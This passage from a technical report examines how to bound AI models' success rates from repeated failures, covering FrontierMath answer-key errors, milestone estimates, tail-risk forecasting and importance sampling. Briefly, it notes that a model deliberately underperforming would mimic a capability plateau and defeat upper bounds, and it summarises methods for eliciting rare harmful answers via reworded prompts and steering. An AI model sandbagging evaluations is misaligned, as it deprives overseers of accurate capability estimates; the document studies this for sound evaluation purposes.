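If a model fails all 100 attempts at a problem, the rule of three puts its success probability p on that problem at no more than about 3%, with 95% confidence. The ten problems together had 1,000 failed attempts, which limits their average p to about 0.3%. Within that limit, a user who made another 100 attempts at each problem could still expect to solve up to 26% of them.

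It is tempting to add the original 32 failures and claim 132 per problem, which would lower the limit for each from 3.0% to 2.2%. But those 32 failures are the reason the problems were in the draw. Any problem selected this way has 32 failures on its record, whatever its p, so they can't also serve as evidence in a test of that problem. Suppose a problem has a p of 2.24%, just at the lower limit. Once selected, it fails all 100 new attempts 10% of the time, so a claim with a stated error rate of 5% would be wrong twice as often as that. (A Bayesian who fits a prior to all 290 problems, solved ones included, may use all 132, because the prior then accounts for the selection.)

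The draw also left out the problems on which GPT-5 was most likely to improve. The ten problems came from the 125 that no model had ever solved, which excluded another 31 that GPT-5 had failed in all 32 runs but at least one other model had solved. If GPT-5 could eventually solve all 31, its pass rate would reach 57%, well above the supposed cap, and the check would still have given the same result.

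Ten problems is a small sample, even of the 125. If a quarter of the 125 had been certain to be solved within 100 attempts, a random ten would still have included none of them about one time in twenty. Epoch AI claims only that the check rules out a "gold mine" of problems that need 100 more tries, and that seems right.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as within reach. Epoch AI imagines a problem that takes ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. Its p is about 1 in 1,000, and the model has an even chance of solving it within 709 attempts, so Epoch AI would still call it within reach. If all ten problems had been of this kind, GPT-5 would have had a 38% chance of failing all 1,000 attempts.

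### Errors in the answer key

If the answer key is wrong for a problem, the grader marks every correct attempt as a failure, so the problem looks impossible no matter how many attempts the model gets. If a share e of the problems has this fault, the measured pass rate can never exceed 1 − e, however good the model is. A flat curve may therefore show the test's ceiling rather than the model's.

Epoch AI had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and it allowed for 10% in its calculation. Since 70% were within reach, the remaining 20% were probably beyond the models of the time.

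There had been warnings that 10% was too low. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated and that apparently nobody had told its author. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a faulty grader was found in January 2026 to have rejected correct answers to one problem from five model configurations, including GPT-5 Pro. Another problem, a public one, contained a mistake, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

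In May, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It published the final figure, 42%, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) in June. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, and corrected 12 of the 50 in Tier 4 and removed seven.

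So faulty problems outnumbered the 30% that Epoch AI had judged to be out of reach. The original calculation subtracted the faulty share from the unreachable share, which now leaves no problems that are both sound and unreachable. Such problems may still exist, because models may have solved some of the faulty ones, for instance where a careless statement still led to the expected answer. Based on the published totals, anywhere from none to all of the 125 unsolved problems could be faulty. If the ten problems in the extra check were typical of the test, about four were faulty, and the 100 failures on each of those may not be evidence of anything about GPT-5.

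GPT-5's own results are the best evidence of how much this mattered. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a listing of the model's results, reports a score of 55% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3. This is higher than the ceiling projected for GPT-5 on the old version with unlimited attempts. The two tests may have used different levels of reasoning effort, but medium and high effort differed by only two points on the old version.

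A rough calculation suggests that errors in the answer key could account for nearly all of the rise from 29% to 55%. If GPT-5 never received credit for a faulty problem, its 29% came entirely from the 57% of problems that were sound. It therefore scored 51% on those, close to the 55% it later got on the corrected set. By the same reasoning, its 46% after 32 attempts would have been about 81% with a correct key. The assumption is crude, and only new repeated runs on the corrected problems could show where the curve flattens. But 81% is so far from 46% that the old plateau should not be used as an estimate of GPT-5's ability.

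Newer models score far higher. Epoch AI reported in June that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 87% on the corrected Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. By September, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem still unsolved by AI, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. These results don't test the October 2025 claim, which was about the models available then. Later models may solve more problems because they are better, even if the earlier models' ceiling was real.

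If a later model independently reaches the answer in the key, and that answer is a large integer or a complicated expression, the problem is almost certainly sound. An evaluator who sees the curve for a rival's model level off can check whether another model or a person has solved the remaining tasks under the same grader. A task that no model or person has solved should not count as evidence of a ceiling until someone has inspected it.

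### Successes that come from guessing

Lucky guesses have the opposite effect to a wrong answer key, because they keep the curve rising past the share of questions the model can actually solve. A model that guesses at random on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

Even a question that isn't multiple choice can be guessed at large k. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers often use to test models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, so there is a 64% chance that at least one of 1,024 guesses is right. Models don't guess uniformly, and their rate on a given problem could be much higher or lower. Epoch AI notes that FrontierMath's answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so guessing probably added almost nothing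 to GPT-5's 46%.

To measure guessing, an evaluator can read the reasoning behind a sample of the successes, particularly on tasks where successes are rare. The evaluator can also change the numbers in a problem and see whether the model still succeeds about as often.

Prior access to the answers would also inflate a curve. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of those held back. On Tier 4, the corresponding rates were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of a leak, although samples this small could hide a modest one.

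### Training that narrows a model's outputs

A real plateau can come from how the developer trained the model, so a different version of the same model may reach a higher level. Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then apply reinforcement learning. In the common form for mathematics and code, a program checks the model's answers, and training makes outputs like those that pass more likely.

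*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given many. This happened in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

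For example, suppose the base model has a p of 10% on every task. Training raises p to 90% on four fifths of the tasks and lowers it to zero on the rest, because the model no longer produces the unusual approaches those tasks need.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 72% |
| 10 | 65% | 80% |
| 16 | 81% | 80% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 80% |

The trained model is far more useful to almost everyone, and its curve is flat from the third or fourth attempt. An evaluator who saw only that curve would put the ceiling at 80%. But someone with the base model could solve every problem, given a hundred attempts and a way to recognise the right answer.

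Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Two replies dispute that. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models at large k often reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another language model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems at every k up to 1,024.

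With that many samples, a model can guess AIME answers, so the objection is strong there. Guessing explains less of the results on code, where a program has to pass tests. Yue and colleagues also read some of the base model's reasoning themselves, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 school word problems that the model rarely solved. The stricter count depends on its judge, which would favour the trained model if it were harsher on the untidy writing of base models.

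The other reply is that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. They report that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model never solved, however many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. No finite number of failures shows that the starting model's p was exactly zero, but it makes little difference to a user whether training creates an ability or raises p from one in a million to one in two.

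The two sides are partly compatible. Short training on a narrow set of problems may concentrate a model on what it already does well, while longer and more varied training may add new abilities. These experiments used models that are small by today's standards, so they don't settle which effect dominates in a frontier model. Either way, a public model's curve is a poor upper bound on what its developer could do, since the developer can retrain the base model. Outsiders can compare the base model with the trained one only if the developer has released both sets of weights. They can't do this for GPT-5, so they can't find out whether training contributed to its plateau. A model that deliberately fails certain tasks would produce the same flat curve.

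### Tools and better-organised effort

On FrontierMath, ChatGPT Agent was slightly behind GPT-5 with one attempt, at 27% to 29%, but ahead after 16, at 49% to 45%. In the pooled runs, it solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, while GPT-5 solved only one such problem in its 32 runs. Epoch AI attributes the difference to web search, which only ChatGPT Agent had. Some FrontierMath problems require adapting an obscure result, and a model that doesn't know the result and can't look it up may fail on every attempt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web search, because ChatGPT Agent differs from GPT-5 in other ways and OpenAI ran it in its own setup.

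The rest of the evidence suggests that the models otherwise solved many of the same problems. Epoch AI sorted its runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 solved problems were solved in at least two of them. Adding more models of the same kind therefore raised the share of problems solved very little, while one system with a new tool raised it by five percentage points. An evaluator whose curve has levelled off will probably learn more by changing the setup than by making the same number of further attempts with the old one.

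Using more computation in a single attempt can replace repeated attempts. On the old version of Tier 4, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 solved 38% of the problems at least once in ten runs, while GPT-5.4 Pro, a more expensive mode, solved the same share in a single run. For one of these problems, which no model had solved before, GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that made much of the intended work unnecessary.

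A harness calls a model many times, splitting a problem into steps, checking the work and sending parts of it back to the model. First Proof (2026), a non-profit project that tests AI on research mathematics, compared five systems on ten problems in October. Thirty experts graded the proofs. GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself, for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that uses Astra as its base model, solved nine for $1,888. Every problem was solved by at least one system, so the three that Astra missed were not beyond AI in general.

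First Proof did not test plain repetition at the same cost, so the two extra problems can't be credited to the harness's organisation alone. For $1,888, Astra could have made about 52 attempts at each problem, enough for a better than even chance of solving any problem with a p above 1.3%. Astra failed its single attempt at each of the three problems, which is compatible with a much higher p. Repetition might therefore have matched the harness on pass@k. But someone would then have had to find the correct proof among 52 candidates, and checking even one candidate per system took a panel of experts. The harness does much of this checking itself, and pass@k does not measure that work.

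A fairer comparison holds the number of attempts fixed, as Wang and colleagues did when they compared varied plans with plain repetition on programming problems. Each attempt with a plan uses more tokens, but the curve for plain repetition was so flat that extra attempts would have done little to close the 16-point gap.

Organisation does not always help. The system built on Kimi K3 also cost about $2,000, slightly more than ProofCouncil, and every solution it submitted had major errors. Reviewers found it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Its score of zero out of ten implies that this system's average success probability on similar problems is at most about 26%. Another harness might get more out of the same weights, and First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to find out how they fail.

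## Can rare successes be estimated without waiting for one?

An evaluator needs about three million failures in a row to show by repeated sampling alone that a success probability is below one in a million. Several methods can estimate such small probabilities with far fewer queries. The evaluator can test the steps of a task separately, extrapolate from prompts that come close to working, or make successes more common and then correct the estimate for that change. Each method makes up for the missing successes with either an assumption about the task or a kind of access that a foreign evaluator may not have.

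### Splitting a task into milestones

A milestone is an intermediate step of a long task that an evaluator can test separately. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in 2024 for tasks that their models almost never completed. The evaluator lists the milestones in order, starts the model from a prepared state just before each one, and counts how often it passes. If the model can finish the task only by passing every milestone in that order, its chance of doing so in one pass is

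p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k,

where p_i is the chance of passing milestone i after passing all the earlier ones.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the model passes each with probability 1/20, so p is 1/400. Out of 100 complete attempts, about 95 will fail at the first milestone and provide no information about the second, and there is a 78% chance that none will succeed. If the evaluator instead makes 100 tries at each milestone, they can expect five successes at each and can multiply the two rates to estimate p. This takes about the same amount of work when each milestone is half the task.

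When a true success rate p is estimated from N tries, the estimate's relative variance (its variance divided by p²) is (1/p − 1)/N. When the errors are small, the relative variance of a product of independent estimates is approximately the sum of their relative variances. In the example, this gives (19 + 19)/N = 38/N for the milestone estimate, compared with 399/N for complete attempts. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, use the same approximation to prove that the milestone estimate never has a larger variance than the complete-attempt estimate for the same N.

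They also tested the estimates on ten tasks whose steps have a natural order, giving GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 100 complete attempts at each task and 100 tries at each milestone. Tries at later milestones started from states the model had reached by itself. When a complete attempt counted only if the model submitted every milestone in order, the estimate's 97.5% interval contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the measured rate was above the interval for seven of the ten. The table shows four of those seven.

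| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Measured rate, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing and running a script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Following clues through folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Calculating quantities of a gas | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Writing scripts for a number sequence | 67% | 75% | 76% |

The last row barely counts as a miss, because 100 complete attempts measure a success rate only to within about eight percentage points. Chance can't plausibly explain the other three misses. The method is meant for estimating rare successes, but its estimate for the script task, which had the rarest success of the ten, was too low by a factor of thirty.

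The estimates were too low because the models had other ways to reach the answer, such as doing the steps in a different order. The product covers only the route the evaluator wrote down, so it can support a claim that a model succeeds at least this often. It is an upper bound only if no other route exists. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as tasks become more complex. For example, someone debugging a large program can often start with any of several faults.

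Even the lower bound depends on the prepared states, and a good starting point can make a model look more capable than it would be by itself. In the script task, only seven of the 100 tries passed the first milestone, and those seven left poor work for the second milestone to build on. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, although the model passed both milestones in order in only 1% of complete attempts.

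### What a failure erases

The milestone method can also turn a record of failures into a much stronger limit on the success rate. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, which had four milestones, two early Gemini models each failed all ten unguided tries at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the limit for such a record at 97.5% confidence. If every milestone has the same success probability p, the usual limit from 40 failures in a row is that p is at most 8.8%. Unequal probabilities that are equally compatible with the record give a smaller product. The chance of passing all four milestones in one go is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Forty failures at the whole task would only have shown that this chance was at most 8.8%.

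Retrying improves a user's chance of success by an amount that depends on how much progress a failure erases. Let B be the number of tries the user can make, where a try is one attempt at a single milestone.

Suppose that every failure sends the model back to the start. To finish, the model needs k successes in a row. This run can end at try k, k + 1, and so on up to B, which gives B − k + 1 possible positions. Each has probability p^k, so the chance of finishing is at most

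(B − k + 1) p^k ≈ B p^k.

The approximation is good when p is small and B is much larger than k, but B p^k is still small, because the model then rarely completes more than one such run.

If the model instead keeps every milestone it has passed, the k successes can fall anywhere among the B tries. There are C(B, k) ways to choose their positions, and each has probability p^k, so the chance of finishing is at most

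C(B, k) p^k ≈ (Bp)^k / k!.

The last step uses C(B, k) = B(B − 1)…(B − k + 1)/k!, whose numerator is close to B^k when B is large. This approximation requires Bp to be small. With four milestones, doubling the tries doubles the risk if failures restart the task, but multiplies it by 16 if progress is kept.

For the record with ten failures at each of four milestones, the first formula bounds the risk at 1% for up to 169 tries. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185 tries, probably because failed runs use up tries, leaving fewer places for a successful run to start. If the model keeps its progress, the 1% bound holds for only 10 tries on the same record. With 185 tries and p at 8.8%, such a model would finish more than 99.9% of the time.

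The restart case also shows how heavily the result depends on the assumptions. The limit is 166 when counted in complete attempts. By the earlier formula for whole-task failures, an evaluator without milestones would need about 61,000 complete attempts, all of them failures, to support the same claim. Forty short tries can replace them only if every successful attempt must pass through the milestones.

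Many tasks lie between the two cases because they save progress at some milestones but not others. The difference between the two cases grows with the size of the campaign. For four milestones, a million tries and a permitted risk of 1 in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 failures if the task restarts and about 16 million if progress is kept. A user who controls the computer can save its state after each milestone and return to it as often as they like, so for most software tasks the evaluator should assume progress is kept. A restart is more plausible when a failure alerts a defender who then locks the attacker out.

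Both limits also assume that a model's chance of passing a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test. A hidden common cause can break this assumption. Suppose some early choice makes every step succeed in 5% of campaigns, and every step fails in the rest. Tests in fresh campaigns would give each of two milestones a 5% chance of success, and the product would be 0.25%. But the model would finish the task in 5% of campaigns.

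The milestone method requires no access to the model's weights, but the evaluator must control the test environment and give the model a record of earlier steps. If the provider hides the model's reasoning, that record will be incomplete.

### Counting an expert's help in bits

When a model cannot pass a milestone at all, Phuong and colleagues let a human expert help it and then estimate how likely the model would have been to succeed alone. This is the expert best-of-N method:

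1. At each step, the evaluator draws N possible outputs from the model.
2. The evaluator sorts them from most to least probable, according to the model itself.
3. The expert picks the first one that seems to make progress.
4. If this is number i on the list, the help costs log₂(i(i + 1)) bits.

Pointing to an item that has probability q takes −log₂ q bits of information, so the formula for the bits in an expert's choice assigns the i-th output a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and all the terms except the first cancel. The evaluator estimates the chance of success without help by multiplying the probabilities of the expert's choices. For example, choosing outputs 1, 3 and 2 gives 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, which corresponds to about 7.2 bits.

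These probabilities do not depend on the model under test. Choosing the first output halves the estimate, even if nearly every output would have been fine. In the simplest task that Højmark and colleagues used, the model had to double a number repeatedly and submit each result, for eight milestones. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave 0.4%, which is what eight first choices would produce (1/2⁸). The estimates were too low for all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured success rates.

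Højmark and colleagues argue that no other conversion from bits to probability would work either. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, each requiring one more bit, until its total matched that of a hard task, but the success rates would still be very different. This seems to rule out estimating success rates from the total alone. The choices themselves still show that a person who can recognise a good next step could guide the model through the task.

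### Forecasting the best prompt among many

A user can also change the prompt, which sometimes matters far more than repeating it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), a language model reworded each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request to the open model Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from less than one in a million to 19%.

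Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how well the best of many prompts will work by testing a much smaller sample. Each prompt has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a single output shows the behaviour of interest. They convert it into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

A p of one in a million has a score of −2.6, one in a thousand has −1.9, and 50% has 0.37. The score grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a forecast made on this scale cannot exceed 100%.

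Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with a score above ψ. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest values of many distributions behave in one of three standard ways. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which ln S is close to a straight line at high scores:

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the sample. In a set of n prompts, the best one should have a score that about one prompt in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives

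ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) converts it back to a probability.

For example, suppose that on the fitted line, one prompt in 100 has a p above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. Between those points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Because the line is straight, every further tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln p by a third of its current value. The forecast p for the best prompt is then 4.6% among 10,000 prompts, 13% among 100,000 and 26% among a million.

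Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for 19 kinds of dangerous information, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They fitted a line through the top ten scores in samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. When they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead, the forecast was too low 72% of the time.

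The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of those same forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, which is a factor of about 3,000. An evaluator can't tell from the ten scores alone whether a forecast is in the more accurate group or the less accurate one.

### When the sample lacks the best kind of prompt

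*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses where the forecast errors come from. One source is that the top score in a sample is, on average, rarer than its rank suggests, which tilts the line towards higher forecasts. This may be part of why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

The more dangerous errors are underestimates. The forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight well beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of prompts that work best. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusually effective approach. A sample of 1,000 has only a 10% chance of including one, while a set of 100,000 will contain about ten. If the sample includes none, the line through its top ten scores describes only the more ordinary prompts.

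Schwarzer and Niekum used toxic prompts from real users to forecast the highest probability, across a larger set of prompts, that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a set of only 2,050. They propose training the model to make its risk easier to forecast, but a foreign evaluator can't train somebody else's model.

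This is a serious weakness in an upper bound on capability, because a skilled user deliberately looks for the rare kind of prompt that works, while the forecast covers a user who draws more prompts from the evaluator's pool. Jones and colleagues also assume that users don't adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

Limited access to the model is another obstacle. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues used the model's token probabilities to calculate the chance of one fixed harmful answer directly, without sampling. This gives every prompt a score, however small its p. An evaluator who sees only text has to estimate p by sampling repeatedly, and a prompt with no successes has no usable score.

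They also tried the method with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 100 outputs per prompt and 500 when fewer than ten prompts had any success. At 100 outputs each, 1,000 prompts take 100,000 queries. The average error in the highest p was 17 percentage points, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether it would exceed 50%. Repeated sampling can therefore help an evaluator use prompts that sometimes work to predict whether others will work often. It can't produce a forecast if no prompt in the sample has worked.

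A set of prompts can be dangerous even if each one rarely succeeds. If a user tries 100,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined chance and found that it could be high even when every prompt's individual chance was low.

### Sampling from a modified model

Importance sampling makes successes more common and then corrects for it exactly. The evaluator draws outputs from a modified model that succeeds more often. Each successful output x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model would produce x and q(x) is the probability that the modified model would. The estimate is

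estimated success probability = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the successful outputs.

This estimate is right on average because the modified model produces x with probability q(x), and q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x). Summing over all successful outputs gives the original model's success probability. The modified model only has to be able to produce every successful output that the original can.

Suppose the original model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the modified one succeeds once in ten, because every successful output is 1,000 times as likely. Each success then has a weight of 0.001. From 500 samples of the modified model, the evaluator can expect 50 successes, which gives an estimated success rate for the original model of 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error is about 13%. It would take over 500,000 attempts with the original model to be that precise, and 500 attempts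 with it would produce no successes 95% of the time.

Real modified models don't raise the probability of every successful output by the same factor. If half of the original model's success probability comes from outputs that the modified model almost never produces, 500 samples will probably miss those outputs and the estimate will be half the true value. The evaluator can't detect this error from the record, which shows plenty of successes and a stable estimate.

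Angell and colleagues built their modified models by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes. They derived the pattern by comparing that activity for safe and unsafe examples. On 313 harmful requests to five small open models, their method matched estimates from plain repetition with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. Estimates this small are only weakly checked, because the comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, which would include only about one success at that rate.

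Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a method that learns from examples of a behaviour may have to wait for the behaviour to occur. They train a modified model without examples, by changing its weights to favour the rare event while limiting how far it drifts from the original. They tested the method on events with known probabilities, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training counted. With 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of repeated runs came within a factor of about 16 of the true probability for a typical event below one in ten million. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million, but not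 from one in a hundred million.

Both methods require the model's weights, which a foreign evaluator can get once the developer publishes them, but not while the model is available only through an interface. In principle, an evaluator could add a helpful hint to the prompt instead of changing the model, sample answers with the hint, and then find the probability of each answer with and without it. This would work only if the interface returned probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies. Angell and colleagues leave methods that rely on this kind of access to future work.

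### Copying promising attempts

Splitting can find rare successes without changing the model. The evaluator pauses a set of attempts partway through, copies the promising ones, drops some of the others, and lets the model continue. Weighting the attempts corrects the estimated success rate for the copying and dropping.

Suppose the evaluator starts 100 attempts, each with a weight of 0.01, and four look promising at the first pause. The evaluator replaces these four with 50 copies, dividing their total weight of 0.04 into 0.0008 each, and keeps 50 of the other 96, giving them a combined weight of 0.96. If five of the promising copies succeed and none of the others do, the estimated success probability is 5 × 0.0008 = 0.4%.

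Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this to partly written answers. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the evaluator decides which attempts are promising, so a bad choice only makes it noisier. With a random choice, 91% of runs on one story prompt gave an estimate of zero, although the true probability was about 1 in 80,000.

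It was hard to choose which attempts to split from the text alone. On the same prompt, splitting was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling when a program scored the text so far. Grouping attempts by the model's internal activity in the early stages raised the efficiency to 2.16 times that of plain sampling. Even then, estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples typically varied by more than the probability being estimated. The text score did better on some other prompts. Outsiders cannot use the grouping method on a closed model because they cannot see its internal activity.

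Long agent tasks may suit an outsider better, because progress is often visible from outside. An evaluator could save the conversation and the computer's state, then copy the runs that had got furthest. Højmark and colleagues suggested replacing fixed milestones with this family of methods. It avoids the main fault of the milestone method, because a run that reaches the goal by an unexpected route still counts with its full weight. Liu and colleagues tested it only on short texts, so its value for agents is unproven.

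An estimate of zero from any of these methods needs particular care. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, note that methods that search for triggering inputs often find none for the rarest events and then return exactly zero. They also show that the best method depends on which errors matter more. In their tests on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate did no better than the other when errors in both directions mattered about equally, but could do better when underestimates were much worse. For an evaluator who wants an upper bound on a rival's model, underestimates are much worse. Both methods they compared use the model's internal activity.

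### What text and output probabilities allow

Some interfaces return the probability of each token in the model's output. If an interface also does this for text that the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For example, an answer of ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 1 in 170,000. The evaluator can calculate this from a single query, whereas waiting for the answer to appear would take about 170,000 attempts on average.

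The result is a lower bound on the success probability, because the same content can take many other forms, and the bound can be extremely loose. As a last resort, Phuong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of every token in a human-written solution to a whole task. The true success rate might be many orders of magnitude higher, since the model could solve the task in many other ways. Estimation is harder still for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. The probability of a correct answer is then an average over all the reasoning that might come before it.

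With text alone, an evaluator can still use splitting on the prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) does this with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find prompts that cause extremely long answers. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the longest answers, makes variations of them, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions that pass each threshold. If 10% pass each of the first two thresholds and 20% of the final set reach the target length, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2%. The paper reports estimates from as few as 200 queries.

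These probabilities are for artificial prompts, which the method assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues stress that the probabilities don't show how often the behaviour would occur in real use. The estimates also changed substantially when they used a different model to build the prompts. The estimates can help compare two models under the same conditions, but they don't give the chance that a user with a sensible prompt would succeed.

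The method also depends on a score that rises gradually towards the target, such as the length of an answer. An exploit either works or doesn't, so the evaluator would need to measure partial progress, such as the number of steps completed in a simulated attack.

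## Which assumptions fail when a rival runs the model?

The bounds in the earlier sections assume that attempts are independent, that the same model makes all of them, and that it performs as well as it can. Evaluators who run a model on their own computers can check the first two assumptions. When they can only query the model through a rival's interface, whether any of the three holds depends on the rival.

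The table lists what can go wrong with a claim based on a success and with an upper limit on the success probability p based on a run of failures.

| Problem | Claim from a success | Claim from failures |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts copy one another or share a hidden cause | Holds, but p may look too high | Limit is too low |
| The interface serves a weaker model | Holds for the rival | Covers only the weaker model |
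| One query hides several tries | Holds for the service | Holds unless the service discards good answers |
| A filter refuses the task | Holds | Covers only the filtered service |
| The model underperforms on purpose | Holds | Fails |
| The rival adds outside help | Fails | Holds |

Only outside help undermines a lower bound. The other problems mostly affect what an evaluator can infer from failures.

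### Attempts that repeat one another

Some interfaces save money by caching answers and returning them when a similar question arrives. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that the provider Fireworks AI disclosed in 2024 that it did this. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 queries and the interface returns each of ten fresh answers 100 times. If all of them fail, the evaluator would report that p is at most 0.3%, but the record contains only ten attempts, so the correct limit is 26%.

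Fixed settings can have the same effect. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeating the query adds almost no evidence. The evaluator cannot always change the temperature. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) surveyed providers in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral all gave users only partial control over the sampling settings.

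A hidden cause is harder to spot than copied answers. Suppose the service treats accounts differently, so that the model succeeds half the time for 10% of them and never for the rest. The average p is 5%, but an evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts from one account has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. With ten accounts and 100 attempts from each, the chance is still 35%. With a separate account for every attempt, it is practically zero.

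Kaur's correction for families of similar prompts also applies here, treating all n attempts at the task as one family. The n attempts measure the average success rate about as precisely as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts, where ρ is the average correlation between two attempts. With ρ = 0.1, 1,000 attempts are about as precise as ten independent ones, and more attempts can't raise this above 1/ρ = 10.

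This figure is a rougher guide when every attempt fails. Suppose all 1,000 attempts share one hidden success rate, which varies between sessions according to a beta distribution with ρ = 0.1. A thousand failures then limit the average p to 6.9%, the same as 42 independent failures. In the cache example, the average correlation is also almost exactly 0.1, but the 1,000 failures count as only ten independent ones. The evaluator therefore needs to know what causes the correlation as well as how large it is.

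The model itself probably adds very little correlation between attempts. *When More Sampling Hurts* compares five sessions in which a small open model made 256 attempts at each of 500 mathematics problems. The success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. Even that would make 1,000 attempts equivalent to about 590 independent ones, but it would barely change any conclusion about a rare success. The researchers ran the model themselves, so the result does not cover correlation that a provider's service introduces.

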